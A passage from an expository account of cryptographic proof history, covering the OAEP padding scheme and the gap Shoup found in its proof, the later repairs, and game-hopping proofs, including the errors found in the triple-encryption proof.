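Plain RSA is not secure in Goldwasser and Micali's game, and their own scheme makes ciphertexts far too long for everyday use. For efficiency, programmers in the early 1990s instead padded the message with random bytes to the length of the modulus and applied RSA once. The company RSA Data Security published a format of this kind in 1991 as its standard PKCS #1.

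In *Optimal Asymmetric Encryption* (1994), Bellare and Rogaway saw no compelling reason to believe that existing padding formats hide the message, because a function can be hard to invert and still leak part of its input. They wanted a format with a security proof, but expected practitioners to ignore it unless it was as efficient as the existing ones, with one RSA operation to encrypt, one to decrypt, and a ciphertext no longer than the modulus.

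### The padding, with small numbers

Optimal Asymmetric Encryption Padding, or OAEP, works with any *trapdoor permutation* f, a trapdoor function that maps strings of a fixed length one-to-one onto strings of the same length. RSA is the usual choice. OAEP also uses two hash functions, G and H, which the proofs treat as random oracles.

Suppose the message is 101. The sender picks a random string r, say 011, and proceeds as follows:

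1. Append a fixed number of zeros to the message. With two zeros this gives 10100.
2. XOR the result with G(r). If G(011) is 11010, this gives s = 01110.
3. XOR r with H(s). If H(01110) is 110, this gives t = 101.
4. Apply f to s and t joined together, 01110101. The output is the ciphertext.

The receiver undoes f, computes r as t XOR H(s), and XORs G(r) with s to recover 10100. If the last two bits are zeros, the message is 101; otherwise the receiver rejects the ciphertext. In the RSA version that Bellare and Rogaway spelled out, r has 128 bits and 128 zeros follow the message.

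An eavesdropper who recovers only part of the input to f learns nothing about the message. Without all of s, the eavesdropper cannot compute H(s), the random string that hides r, and without all of r, cannot compute G(r), the random string that hides the message. Bellare and Rogaway used this to prove that anyone who can tell the encryptions of two messages apart can also invert f, and nobody has disputed that part of their work.

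### Answering decryption requests without the key

The zeros are there for attackers who do more than listen. A reduction that runs a chosen-ciphertext adversary has to answer its decryption requests. It cannot decrypt in the normal way, since it doesn't have the private key. (If it did, it could invert f without any help.)

The random oracle model offers a way around this. The reduction supplies all the hash values, so it has a list of every string the adversary has hashed. When the adversary submits a ciphertext, the reduction tries each r on the list for G with each s on the list for H. For each pair, it computes the corresponding t, applies f and compares the result with the ciphertext. If a pair matches, the reduction can compute the message; otherwise it rejects.

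Rejecting is almost always correct, because if the adversary never asked for G(r), then G(r) is a fresh random string and the decrypted text ends in 128 zeros with probability 1 in 2^128. An adversary who produces a valid ciphertext has therefore almost certainly made the hash queries needed to build it, and in that sense already knows the message. Bellare and Rogaway called this property *plaintext awareness* and proved that OAEP has it.

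Bellare and Rogaway then claimed that a secure plaintext-aware scheme also withstands chosen-ciphertext attacks, since decryption requests are useless to someone who already knows the answers. They also claimed that it is *non-malleable*, meaning that nobody can turn a ciphertext into a different one whose message is meaningfully related to the original message. "We omit proofs of this, but the intuition is quite clear," they wrote. The paper thanks the anonymous Eurocrypt reviewers for comments and corrections. Its theorems about OAEP are correct, but the claim that mattered most to users appeared in a remark between the theorems, with no proof for a referee to check.

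### Before and after the target

The remark was also ambiguous, because cryptographers had two definitions of a chosen-ciphertext attack. Naor and Yung's 1990 definition lets the adversary request decryptions only until it receives the target ciphertext. People call this a lunchtime attack, after an intruder who uses the machine while its owner is out. Rackoff and Simon's 1991 definition, the *adaptive* attack, lets the adversary continue afterwards and rules out only decryption of the target itself. Bellare and Rogaway did not specify which they meant, but they credited Naor and Yung with achieving "chosen-ciphertext security", which suggests the weaker definition. OAEP meets that one, because plaintext awareness as they defined it is enough for lunchtime security. It is not enough for non-malleability, though, so the remark is wrong under either definition.

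In *Relations Among Notions of Security for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1998) compared six notions of security, which combine two goals (hiding the message and non-malleability) with three attacks (no decryption requests, lunchtime requests and adaptive requests). For each pair of notions, they either proved that the first implies the second or, assuming that some scheme meets the first, constructed one that meets the first but not the second. The two goals are equivalent under adaptive attack, and a scheme that achieves them under that attack meets all six notions. A scheme that hides messages under lunchtime attack may be malleable even to an adversary who makes no decryption requests.

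They conceded that the adaptive game looks artificial, since it is odd for someone to be able to decrypt everything except the one ciphertext they care about. But they pointed out that protocols for agreeing on session keys create this situation, and proposed that "chosen-ciphertext attack" should mean the adaptive kind from then on.

The 1998 paper also changed the definition of plaintext awareness. In the 1994 version, the adversary has only ciphertexts that it made itself. A real attacker also picks up other people's ciphertexts, without knowing what their senders hashed. Bellare and colleagues therefore gave the adversary a box that encrypts messages for it, and left the box's hash queries off the list that the reduction works from. They called the change a small but important refinement, and proved that this stronger form of plaintext awareness does imply security against adaptive attacks.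 The 1994 proof had established only the weaker form for OAEP, but the 1998 paper listed OAEP among the plaintext-aware schemes without a new proof.

Cryptographers have continued to refine these definitions. In *On the Security Notions for Public-Key Encryption Schemes*, Phan and Pointcheval (2004) showed that no number of requests after the target can replace a single request before it, and no number before can replace a single one after. Koblitz and Menezes recount that in 2009 Bellare, Hofheinz and Kiltz found several discrepancies in the definition of the adaptive attack, which cryptographers had thought settled.

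### Into the standards

In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke the old PKCS #1 format as web servers used it in SSL, the forerunner of TLS. He needed only to learn whether each ciphertext he submitted was correctly formatted. The company behind RSA adopted OAEP in version 2.0 of PKCS #1, and the standards group IEEE P1363 adopted it too.

Robshaw and Staddon (1999) wrote *A Note on the Security of the OAEP-Enhanced RSA Public-Key Encryption Scheme* on behalf of RSA Laboratories for customers who wondered how far to trust the new format. They said that OAEP resists adaptive chosen-ciphertext attacks and that its security is tightly bound to that of RSA, and they thanked Bellare and Rogaway for a careful review of the note. They also had good evidence, since OAEP withstood Bleichenbacher's attack, which nobody had thought of when Bellare and Rogaway designed the scheme.

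### The request that defeats the reduction

Shoup's *OAEP Reconsidered*, circulated in 2000 and published in 2001, pointed out that the argument omits the hashing the challenger does to produce the target ciphertext. That hashing fixes G(r*), where r* is the target's random string, even though the adversary never asked for it. If the adversary can make a new ciphertext that uses the same r*, there is no fresh random string to spoil the zeros, and the ciphertext is valid.

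In the small example, the target contains s = 01110 and t = 101. Suppose for the moment that the adversary knows both. It wants to flip the last bit of the message, so it flips the third bit of s and gets 01010. Say H(01010) is 001. To keep r* unchanged, the adversary XORs t with the old and new values of H, 110 and 001, and gets 010. It applies f to 01010010 and asks for the decryption. The receiver computes r as 001 XOR 010 = 011, which is r*, and then G(011) XOR 01010 = 10000. The last two bits are the required zeros, so the receiver returns the first three, 100. The adversary flips the last bit back and has the original message, 101.

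The reduction would have rejected the same request, since the adversary never asked for any value of G. The reduction cannot fix this by adding r* to its list, because it doesn't know r*. The target is the string it is trying to invert, and anyone who has both r* and the target's s has already inverted it. The 1994 argument holds up against lunchtime attacks because decryption requests in those attacks come before the adversary receives the target, when there is no r* to reuse.

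An adversary who knows s and t has already inverted f, but the reduction can use this only if the adversary's hash queries reveal both values. This adversary hashes only the old and new values of s, so the reduction learns s but not t.

### Why no ordinary reduction can close the gap

Shoup showed that for some permutations the adversary might not have to invert f to carry out the attack. Suppose f0 is a trapdoor permutation on short strings, and anyone can compute f0(t XOR d) from f0(t) and any string d without learning t. Let f leave s as it is and apply f0 to t. This f is still hard to invert, because nobody can recover t without the trapdoor. But the adversary can read s = 01110 directly from the ciphertext. It asks for the two values of H, XORs them to get 111, and turns f0(101) into f0(010). Then it submits 01010 followed by f0(010), and the attack succeeds.

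Nobody knows whether an f0 with this property exists. Shoup proved that one exists in an imaginary setting where every algorithm can call a certain extra function. This rules out a general proof of OAEP's security by the usual kind of reduction, which cryptographers call *black-box*. Such a reduction runs the adversary and f without using any details of how they work, so if it were valid, it would also be valid in the imaginary setting, where OAEP with f0 is insecure.

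RSA comes uncomfortably close to having the bad property, because anyone can turn the RSA encryption of t into the encryption of t times d. If Bellare and Rogaway had combined r with H(s) by multiplication instead of XOR, the same attack would work with RSA in place of f0.

### Two repairs

Shoup's own repair, OAEP+, replaces the zeros with a third hash, computed from r and the message. An adversary who alters the message and keeps r* now needs the hash of r* with the new message. The challenger never computed that value, so the adversary has to query it, which puts both r* and the new message on the reduction's list. The proof covers any trapdoor permutation. An early draft also claimed a proof for a variant that hashes the message without r, but Jean-Sébastien Coron pointed out that the claim was wrong. Shoup then found that the variant has the same weakness as OAEP.

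The other repair leaves the scheme alone and uses special properties of RSA. Shoup proved the scheme secure for RSA with exponent 3, where an algorithm by Don Coppersmith can compute t once s is known, so the reduction can decrypt without r. Coppersmith had regarded his algorithm as a reason to avoid exponent 3. The method does not work for the popular exponent 65,537, because t would have to be shorter than one bit.

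Four other researchers had a proof for every exponent by December 2000, in *RSA-OAEP is Still Alive!* The full version is *RSA–OAEP Is Secure under the RSA Assumption* (Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues, 2004). They noticed that an adversary can reuse r* only by luck unless it has asked for H at the target's s, because until then r* looks random to it. So any adversary that exploits the gap reveals s. OAEP is therefore secure if it is hard to find even s from the ciphertext, which is a stronger assumption than that f is hard to invert. The artificial f above does not satisfy this assumption, because its output reveals s directly.

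For RSA the stronger assumption follows from the usual one, because anyone who can find most of the hidden number can find all of it. Suppose N = 10,403 and a box reveals all but the last digit of any encrypted number. For one ciphertext it returns 482_. The reduction multiplies that ciphertext by the encryption of a random number, say 3,571, which multiplies the hidden number by 3,571 modulo N. For the new ciphertext the box returns 984_. Only 7 fits both answers as the last digit of the hidden number, which is therefore 4,827, and 3,571 × 4,827 leaves a remainder of 9,849 when divided by N. At real key sizes the missing part has at least 2^128 possible values, but a short calculation still finds the right one.

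### What the repaired theorem is worth

Running the adversary twice makes the bound loose. If the adversary succeeds with advantage ε, each run succeeds with probability around ε/2, and the reduction solves RSA with probability only about ε²/4. The reduction also has to try all pairs of hash queries. If the adversary makes q queries to each hash function, this takes time proportional to q²k³, where k is the length of the modulus in bits.

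Suppose an attacker makes 2^60 queries to each function and always wins. Ignoring constant factors, the reduction's running time compares with the usual estimates for factoring as follows:

| Modulus | Time for the reduction | Time to factor the modulus |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 bits | 2^152 | 2^80 |
| 3,072 bits | 2^156 | 2^128 |
| 7,680 bits | 2^160 | 2^192 |

The proof produces a contradiction only when the reduction is faster than factoring. At 1,024 bits, the common modulus length at the time, such an attack on OAEP would be consistent with everything cryptographers believe about RSA. The theorem begins to rule it out somewhere between 3,072 and 7,680 bits. Boldyreva's *Strengthening Security of RSA-OAEP* notes that the guarantee is even weaker in practice, because the proof gives the adversary only one target ciphertext and real attackers collect many.

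Part of this weakness was already present in the 1994 theorem about eavesdroppers, where the running time grows with the product of the two query counts. Bellare and Rogaway listed this as an open problem. Robshaw and Staddon called the reduction tight because their definition of tightness covered only the probability of success, not the running time. OAEP+ also has the quadratic running time, but it avoids squaring the advantage, which Shoup suggested might be a reason to prefer it.

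### What cryptographers concluded about review

Stern and Pointcheval, who had helped to write the repair, recalled with colleagues in *Flaws in Applying Proof Methodologies to Signature Schemes* (2002) that the discovery "came as a shock". The paper's authors argued that provable security had become a requirement for new standards, but people had overlooked that "proofs also need time to be validated through public discussion". They saw the danger in ambiguities about the security model, such as the two meanings of a chosen-ciphertext attack, rather than in plain mathematical errors. They found similar ambiguities in proofs for two signature schemes, partly during an evaluation commissioned by Japan's Cryptrec programme. Choo, Boyd and Hitchcock later added examples from key-exchange protocols in *Errors in Computational Complexity Proofs for Protocols*.

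Allowing time for discussion is good advice, but a lack of time doesn't fully explain this case. OAEP had six years of public attention, and in 1998 some of the field's leading specialists rewrote the definition that the missing step depended on. Anyone who reread the published proofs would have found them sound. To find the gap, they had to notice that two correct results could not be combined, because one was about the old plaintext awareness and the other about the new. If a referee had asked for the omitted proof in 1994, that request would probably have done more good than several years of discussion, because the authors would have had to decide which attack they meant.

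Shoup's paper also reached programmers. The standards body ETSI hosts a copy of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A comment in the code warns of problems with the original security proof and refers readers to the two proofs for RSA.

### Why the scheme survived

Nobody had to withdraw OAEP, and PKCS #1 kept it in version 2.1. The attack needs a permutation that exposes s and lets the adversary alter t, and RSA does not expose s unless it can be fully inverted. Shoup wrote that RSA-OAEP is secure "essentially by accident, rather than by design". That seems right about the zeros, which do not serve the purpose Bellare and Rogaway intended. It is a little harsh about the rest of the design, since hashing s forces an adversary to reveal it.

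OAEP's security proof still depends on the random oracle model. Kiltz and Pietrzak, in *On the Security of Padding-Based Encryption Schemes*, showed that without random oracles, no black-box reduction can prove chosen-ciphertext security for OAEP or any similar padding, even with an ideal trapdoor permutation.

In 2001, James Manger found an attack on RSA-OAEP that did not use the gap in the proof. Koblitz and Menezes describe him decrypting messages by observing how an implementation rejected invalid ciphertexts, for example which error message it returned or how long it took to fail. In the security game, the decryption box gives the same answer to every invalid ciphertext and takes no measurable time, so neither the 1994 argument nor its repairs covered his attack.

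## Game-hopping: the triple encryption proof and the bugs found in it

Anyone checking a reduction like the one for OAEP must follow its whole interaction with the adversary and ask at each point whether the adversary could notice a difference from the real game. Reviewers often missed errors. Koblitz and Menezes later compiled a table of major security claims with fallacious proofs. It begins with OAEP, a 2002 result of Coron's on signature schemes (the error was found ten years later), and Boneh and Franklin's 2003 paper on identity-based encryption.

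Two papers that appeared online on 30 November 2004 both proposed replacing the one large step from the scheme to the assumption with a series of small ones. Shoup's *Sequences of Games* (2004) is a short tutorial. Bellare and Rogaway went further and wrote every game as a computer program, in a paper published at Eurocrypt 2006 as *The Security of Triple Encryption and a Framework for Code-Based Game-Playing Proofs*. In the full version they warned that many proofs had become "essentially unverifiable" and that cryptography might be approaching a "crisis of rigor". Barthe, Grégoire and Zanella-Béguelin soon repeated the claim about unverifiable proofs as fact in *Formal Certification of Code-Based Cryptographic Proofs*.

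The idea behind game-hopping predates the triple encryption proof. Goldwasser and Micali's hybrid argument already moved from one distribution to another in small steps, and in the 1990s Kilian and Rogaway wrote games as code to analyse DESX, which strengthens DES with little extra computation.

### Small changes with known costs

A game-hopping proof begins with the scheme's security game, which Shoup numbers Game 0. The author changes one detail to get Game 1, another to get Game 2, and so on, until the adversary's chance of winning is obvious. For an encryption scheme, the ciphertext in the last game usually does not depend on the message, so the adversary wins exactly half the time. Each change is a *game hop*, and the author must bound how much it can change the adversary's chance of winning. If there are two hops, and they change that chance by at most 0.001 and 0.002, the adversary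 wins the real game at most 50.3% of the time.

Shoup found that three types of hop are enough in practice. In a hop based on *indistinguishability*, the author replaces one value with another that no feasible algorithm can distinguish from it. An adversary that behaved differently afterwards would be an algorithm for telling them apart. In a hop based on a *failure event*, the two games run identically unless something unlikely happens, such as a lucky guess. A *bridging step* prepares for the next hop by computing some value in a different way, without changing anything the adversary can see.

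Game hops that use failure events rely on what Shoup calls the *Difference Lemma*. Let A be the event that the adversary wins one game, B the event that it wins the next, and F the failure event. Suppose that whenever F does not happen, A happens exactly when B does. Then the probabilities of A and B differ by at most the probability of F.

To prove this, split each probability according to whether F happens:

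- Pr[A] = Pr[A and F] + Pr[A and not F]
- Pr[B] = Pr[B and F] + Pr[B and not F]

The last terms in the two lines are equal by assumption, so they cancel when we subtract, leaving the difference between Pr[A and F] and Pr[B and F]. Both probabilities lie between 0 and Pr[F], so they are at most Pr[F] apart. If F happens in 1% of runs and the adversary wins one game 53% of the time, it wins the other between 52% and 54% of the time. Shoup calls the lemma "completely trivial" but thinks people use it so often that it deserves a name.

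Bounding the probability of F is usually the hard part. If the author can't do this in either neighbouring game, they can carry the event through further hops and bound its probability in a later game, where the adversary has less useful information. Shoup notes that this is sometimes the only way to avoid a circular argument.

### ElGamal encryption in two games

Shoup's first example is ElGamal encryption, a public-key scheme from the 1980s. It works in a *group*, here a set of numbers that we can multiply and divide without leaving the set. For example, the powers of 2 modulo 23 are 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1, and then they repeat, so they form a group of eleven elements.

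All arithmetic in this example is modulo 23. The receiver picks a secret exponent, say x = 3, and publishes 2^3 = 8. To send the message 6, the sender picks a random exponent, say y = 5, and computes 2^5 = 9 and a mask, 8^5 = 16. The sender transmits 9 and the masked message, 16 × 6 = 4. The receiver computes the mask as 9^3 = 16 and divides 4 by it to recover 6. Both parties get the same mask because 8^5 and 9^3 both equal 2^(xy).

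The scheme depends on the *decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption* (DDH), which is that no feasible algorithm can tell the triple (2^x, 2^y, 2^(xy)) from (2^x, 2^y, 2^z), where x, y and z are random. In the example, the algorithm must tell 8, 9 and 16 from 8, 9 and a random element of the group. This is easy in a group of eleven elements, because anyone can list all the powers of 2, but the groups used in practice are far too large for that.

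The number of elements in the group should also be prime. Goldwasser and Micali had pointed out that among the powers of 3 modulo 7, anyone can tell even exponents from odd ones. In such a group, 2^(xy) would have an even exponent exactly when x or y is even. A random third element would have the matching parity only half the time, so checking parity would refute DDH.

Game 0 is the usual game with two messages and a coin toss. Game 1 is the same except that the challenger multiplies the message by a random group element instead of the real mask.

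In Game 1 the adversary wins exactly half the time, even with unlimited computing power. Suppose the messages are 6 and 13 and the second part of the ciphertext is 4. The mask was 16 if the message was 6 and 18 if the message was 13, since 16 × 6 = 96 and 18 × 13 = 234 both leave remainder 4 when divided by 23. Each mask has probability 1 in 11, so the ciphertext carries no information about the coin.

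For the hop from Game 0 to Game 1, we build an algorithm D for the DDH problem. D receives three group elements. It gives the adversary the first as the public key, puts the second into the ciphertext and uses the third as the mask. D tosses the coin itself and outputs 1 if the adversary guesses it correctly. If the third element is 2^(xy), the adversary is playing Game 0, and if it is random, the adversary is playing Game 1. So D's advantage is exactly the difference between the adversary's chances of winning the two games. An adversary that wins Game 0 51% of the time (an advantage of 0.02) gives a DDH algorithm with an advantage of 0.01.

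Real messages are bit strings rather than group elements, so in a variant of the scheme the sender hashes the mask and XORs the result with the message. The proof then needs one more hop, which replaces the hash of a random group element with a random string. The final bound is the sum of two terms, one for DDH and one for the hash function, and a reader can check each separately.

### Games as programs

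Shoup treats a game as any clearly described random experiment. Bellare and Rogaway treat it as a piece of code, with procedures that set up the variables, answer the adversary's queries, and decide the outcome. They turn one game into the next by editing the code.

Failure events appear as a variable called *bad*, which starts as false and, once set to true, stays true. Two games are *identical-until-bad* if their code differs only in what follows a statement that sets *bad*. Bellare and Rogaway's Fundamental Lemma states that an adversary's advantage in telling two such games apart is at most the probability that *bad* becomes true. This is the Difference Lemma again, but a reader or a program can now check its condition by comparing the code of the two games line by line. Bellare and Rogaway also observe that "After bad is set, nothing matters", meaning that a proof writer can change any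 code that runs after *bad* is set without affecting the probability of setting it.

Their standard example is the *switching lemma*, which bounds the error introduced by treating a block cipher as a random function, as the proofs for CBC-MAC and counter mode did. An adversary making q queries can distinguish a random function on n-bit blocks from a random permutation with an advantage of at most q(q − 1)/2^(n+1).

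In the proof, Bellare and Rogaway write both boxes as one program. We can assume that the adversary never asks for the same input twice, since it would learn nothing. For each new input X, the box does the following:

1. Pick Y at random from all n-bit strings.
2. If Y is the answer to an earlier query, set *bad* to true. In Game P only, also pick a new Y at random from the strings that have not been answers yet.
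3. Record that X goes to Y, and return Y.

In Game R the adversary always gets a fresh random string, so the box is a random function. In Game P the adversary gets a random string among those not yet used, because either the original Y was unused or the box drew an unused string in the second step. So in Game P the box is a random permutation.

Both games can draw all their random choices, including the adversary's, from one list of coin tosses. If a list never leads to *bad* being set, the adversary gets the same answers and gives the same verdict in both games. Only lists that set *bad* can contribute to the adversary's advantage, so the advantage is at most the probability that Game R sets *bad*. At the i-th query there are at most i − 1 earlier answers to hit, so the probability of a hit is at most (i − 1)/2^n. Over q queries, these probabilities add up to at most (0 + 1 + ... + (q −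 1))/2^n, which is q(q − 1)/2^(n+1).

For q = 2^32 queries, the bound depends heavily on the block length:

| Block length | Data in 2^32 blocks | Bound on the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bits (DES) | about 34 gigabytes | 1/2 |
| 128 bits (AES) | about 69 gigabytes | 2^-65, or about 1 in 37 billion billion |

The figure for 64 bits is close to the true value, because an adversary that looks for a repeated answer has an advantage of at least 0.3q(q − 1)/2^n, which is 0.3 in this case.

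### The error in the usual proof

Bellare and Rogaway found a subtle error in the standard proof of the switching lemma, a result cryptographers had long known. The proof, by Impagliazzo and Rudich, relies on the remark that a random function looks just like a random permutation if its answers never collide. From this, Impagliazzo and Rudich inferred that an adversary is as likely to answer "1" with a permutation as with a random function, given that no collision occurred. *Programming Language Techniques for Cryptographic Proofs* (Barthe et al., 2010) recounts the error and the counterexample Bellare and Rogaway gave.

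The equation fails because an adversary may stop early. Take blocks of a single bit, and an adversary that asks for f(0). If the answer is 0, it stops and outputs 1. If the answer is 1, it also asks for f(1) and then outputs 0. With a random permutation it outputs 1 half the time. For a random function there are four equally likely cases:

| f(0) | f(1) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Stops after one query, outputs 1 |
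| 0 | 1 | Stops after one query, outputs 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Makes both queries, no collision, outputs 0 |
| 1 | 1 | Makes both queries, collision |

In three of the four cases the adversary has not received two equal answers, and it outputs 1 in two of those three. The conditional probability is therefore 2/3, not 1/2. A run that ends early has fewer chances of a collision, so conditioning on no collision gives short runs too much weight.

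The lemma is true, and the old argument is correct for adversaries that always make exactly q different queries. Shoup's proof makes that assumption, which Barthe and colleagues consider an unnecessary restriction. They also remark that Bellare and Rogaway's bound on the probability of *bad* was still informal. Lochbihler, Sefidgar and Bhatt have since verified the lemma by computer in *Game-based cryptography in HOL* (2025).

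### Why encrypt three times

The main theorem of the Eurocrypt paper concerned how much security triple encryption adds over single encryption, a question that had been open for decades. The 56-bit keys of DES became too short as computers grew faster. Banks and other users did not want to replace their equipment, so they applied DES three times with independent keys.

Encrypting twice adds little security. Suppose an attacker has a block X and its double encryption Y. The attacker encrypts X under all 2^56 keys, decrypts Y under all 2^56 keys and looks for a value that occurs in both lists. A few more known plaintext-ciphertext pairs rule out false matches. This *meet-in-the-middle* attack takes about 2^57 cipher operations, although there are 2^112 pairs of keys.

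Nobody knew an equally good attack on triple encryption, but nobody had proved that none exists. A reduction to the security of DES would not have settled the question, because DES is not secure against an attacker with time for 2^57 operations, who can find the key by trying all of them. Bellare and Rogaway therefore worked in the ideal cipher model.

In their game the adversary has a box that encrypts and decrypts under any key it names. It also has a second box, which holds either the triple encryption under three secret keys or a random permutation unrelated to the cipher, and it must tell which. Only the number of queries q counts, and the adversary may use unlimited computing time. For the DES key and block lengths the theorem gives

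advantage ≤ 736q²/2^168 + 10.7 × (q/2^88)^(2/3) + 12/2^56.

An adversary needs at least 2^55 queries to reach an advantage of one half against single encryption, 2^55.5 against double encryption and 2^78.5 against triple encryption. The best published attack on triple encryption, by Stefan Lucks, needs about 2^90. The theorem also covers the standard form of triple DES, in which the middle step decrypts instead of encrypting. It does not cover the variant that uses the same key for the first and third steps, for which better attacks exist.

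The theorem leaves out everything that makes DES different from a random cipher. For example, flipping every bit of a DES key and message also flips every bit of the ciphertext, and an attacker can use this to save some work. Triple encryption also keeps DES's 64-bit blocks, so the switching lemma still gives a bound of one half after 2^32 blocks.

### How the proof goes

Suppose the secret keys are K0, K1 and K2, where K0 sends block 2 to 5, K1 sends 5 to 1 and K2 sends 1 to 6. Triple encryption then sends 2 to 6, and the proof is about the chance that the adversary finds a path like 2 → 5 → 1 → 6.

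It starts with a bridging step. Instead of drawing three random ciphers and computing the triple encryption from them, the game draws the triple encryption and the ciphers under K0 and K1 at random, and defines the cipher under K2 as whatever completes each path. The probabilities come out the same. After this step, the two cases differ only in the cipher under K2, which either completes the paths or is independent of everything else. (A separate hop, which costs 6/2^56, makes sure that the three keys are different.)

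Next, Bellare and Rogaway remove the second box. The adversary's advantage is an average over all the permutations the box could hold, so for some permutation S the advantage is at least that average. They build S into the adversary. Nobody knows how to find S, and a program with unfindable data built into it caused a great deal of trouble in the HMAC dispute. Building in S is harmless here because the theorem has no hardness assumption for the resulting program to violate.

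The adversary can now query only the cipher box. Two of the three ciphers behave the same in both cases, so it should see no difference until it has followed a path through all three. The code therefore records the queries under the secret keys and sets a flag when the adversary already has two connected links and asks for the third. Bellare and Rogaway's proof needed two bounds.

The first concerns an adversary that never sets the flag. If it makes h queries under the secret keys, its advantage in telling the two cases apart is at most 2.5h²/2^64. It doesn't know the keys, so each query hits one of them with probability 3/2^56. Even with 2^78 queries, it averages only about 12.6 million hits. Most of the middle term in the theorem comes from allowing for runs with more hits than average.

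The other bound limits the probability of setting the flag. When the ciphers are all independent, the answers do not depend on which keys are secret, so we can imagine drawing the secret keys after the adversary has finished. The probability then depends on how many triples of keys its queries connect into a path. There are q² ways to choose the first and third links, and the middle link must then lead from one given block to another. In a random cipher with 2^56 keys and 2^64 blocks, most pairs of blocks have no key that maps one to the other, and almost certainly no pair has more than 184. So at most about 184q² of the 2^168 triples of keys are connected.

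This count also explains why a third encryption helps so much. The third key multiplies the number of key combinations by 2^56, but the number of paths the adversary can build by only 184.

### Two bugs

Gaži and Maurer, in *Cascade Encryption Revisited*, reported in 2009 that this proof was wrong in two places. Both errors concern the flag.

To bound the advantage of an adversary that never sets the flag, Bellare and Rogaway moved to a simpler game with three permutation boxes numbered 0, 1 and 2. Boxes 0 and 1 are the ciphers under K0 and K1. Box 2 is the cipher under K2 followed by the inverse of S. In the example, S sends 2 to 6, so box 2 sends 1 to 2 where the cipher sends 1 to 6. A completed path returns to where it began, as in 2 → 5 → 1 → 2.

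Suppose the adversary starts in the middle of the path. It asks for the encryption of 5 under K1 and gets 1, then asks for the encryption of 1 under K2 and gets 6. Because it knows S, it can compute that S sends 2 to 6. It then asks for the encryption of 2 under K0 and gets 5, the value it started with. If the cipher under K2 were independent, this would almost never happen with real block lengths, so these three queries distinguish the two cases.

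In the game with three boxes, the earlier queries form the path 5 → 1 → 2 and the last query is for its next link, which sets the flag. In the game with the cipher, the path ends at 6 and the last query is about 2, so the flag is not set. The two flags have the same name in the code, and the proof treated them as the same event, so its bound on the flag in the cipher game did not cover the queries that mattered in the game with boxes. Gaži and Maurer call a path with such a jump, here from 6 to 2, a *disconnected chain*.

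The other mistake was in the counting. The final game checked only for paths that use the keys in the order K0, K1, K2. Paths in the order K1, K2, K0 or K2, K0, K1 also set the flag, so the count has to include them.

Bellare and Rogaway had fixed the counting mistake in version 3.0 of their full paper, but the problem with disconnected chains remained in a different form. Gaži and Maurer demonstrated this with a short adversary that makes the three queries above.

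They repaired the proof by counting the disconnected chains too. With three encryptions there are three types of path to count, and each satisfies the same bound. The corrected theorem for DES is

advantage ≤ 1104q²/2^168 + 3.95 × (q/2^88)^(2/3) + 4.5/2^56.

| Number of queries | Bound of 2006 | Corrected bound of 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| 2^70 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 2^74 | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| 2^78 | 29% | 31% |
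| 2^78.5 | 49% | 59% |

The repaired theorem is weaker near the limit but stronger well below it, because Gaži and Maurer also improved other steps. An adversary now needs about 2^78.4 queries for an advantage of one half, so the practical conclusion is the same. They also showed that longer chains of encryptions add more security if the key is shorter than the block. Five encryptions with DES are secure up to about 2^83 queries, and the bound approaches roughly 2^88 as the number of encryptions grows.

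Writing the games as code made these errors easy to locate, although it did not prevent them and the Eurocrypt program committee did not catch them. Gaži and Maurer could point to one false inequality and one pair of mismatched flags, and the rest of the proof could stay. The OAEP gap was much harder to describe because the failed step had never been written out.

### A rival method with a similar problem

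Gaži and Maurer repaired the proof with Maurer's theory of *random systems* rather than Bellare and Rogaway's code-based games. The theory describes a box only by the probability of each answer, given the queries and answers so far. Two boxes with the same probabilities count as the same object, however they work inside. Gaži and Maurer thought this made the main argument easier to follow.

It also let Gaži and Maurer generalise the Difference Lemma, which needs two games that are identical until a failure. In the triple encryption proof, the games are only very similar before that point. Their version adds the probability of the failure to the adversary's advantage in telling the games apart while neither has failed.

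Work with random systems has contained mistakes too. Maurer proved that, under certain conditions, an *adaptive* adversary, which chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers, is no more likely to cause a given event than one that fixes all its queries in advance. Jetchev, Özen and Stam report in *Understanding Adaptivity* that later authors used this theorem without one of its conditions, and that the only published proof of that version contained an error.

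Their counterexample is an adversary that looks for an input that a random permutation leaves unchanged. Take a permutation of the numbers 0, 1 and 2, and allow two queries. An adversary that decides in advance to ask for 0 and 1 finds an unchanged input half the time. An adaptive adversary first asks for 0. If the answer is 1, then 1 cannot be unchanged, since no two inputs share an output, so the adversary asks for 2. If the answer is 2, it asks for 1. This succeeds two times in three. Jetchev and colleagues checked the papers that had relied on the faulty version, and as far as they could tell, every security claim was still true.

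### One rule, several places to put it

Writing a game as code also forces an author to be precise about definitions, which Rogaway argued in 2004 had changed cryptography more than any algorithm or proof. For example, an adversary in a chosen-ciphertext attack may not have the target ciphertext decrypted. This rule sounds complete in English, but anyone who writes it as a program has to decide which line enforces it.

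In 2009 Bellare, Hofheinz and Kiltz compared the ways of defining this rule. It can apply only after the adversary has received the target, or to the whole game, including requests made before the target existed. The game can count a violation as a loss, or the definition can consider only adversaries that never commit one. Published definitions had combined these options differently. Bellare, Hofheinz and Kiltz proved that the resulting definitions are not all equivalent for public-key encryption, although most cryptographers had assumed that the choice did not matter.

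A contrived scheme shows the difference. It modifies a secure scheme by having the receiver also choose a random secret message m and publish f(m), where f is hard to invert and never gives two messages the same value. To encrypt a message, the sender first applies f to it. If the result equals the published value, the ciphertext is the word "special". Otherwise, the sender encrypts as usual. The receiver decrypts "special" to m.

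Suppose the rule applies only after the target appears. The adversary first asks for the decryption of "special" and learns m. It then names m and some other message, and checks whether the target is "special". It always wins, so the scheme is insecure.

Suppose the rule applies to the whole game and a violation counts as a loss. The adversary then loses if the challenger encrypts m, because the target is "special", which it has already had decrypted, and wins if the challenger encrypts the other message. Overall it does no better than guessing. Without that early request it has no way of finding m, so the scheme is secure by this definition.

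A definition that accepts this scheme is hard to defend, because a request made before the target exists cannot be an attempt to cheat. In Bellare and Rogaway's code, the obvious way to write the rule gives the better definition. The decryption procedure compares each request with the target, and a comparison with a variable that has no value yet is false, so the rule has no effect until there is a target.

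Bellare, Hofheinz and Kiltz also showed that the definitions are equivalent for *key encapsulation*, where the public-key method only transports a random key. The adversary chooses no messages in this setting, so it cannot steer the challenger towards a ciphertext it has already had decrypted.

### Where game hops help less

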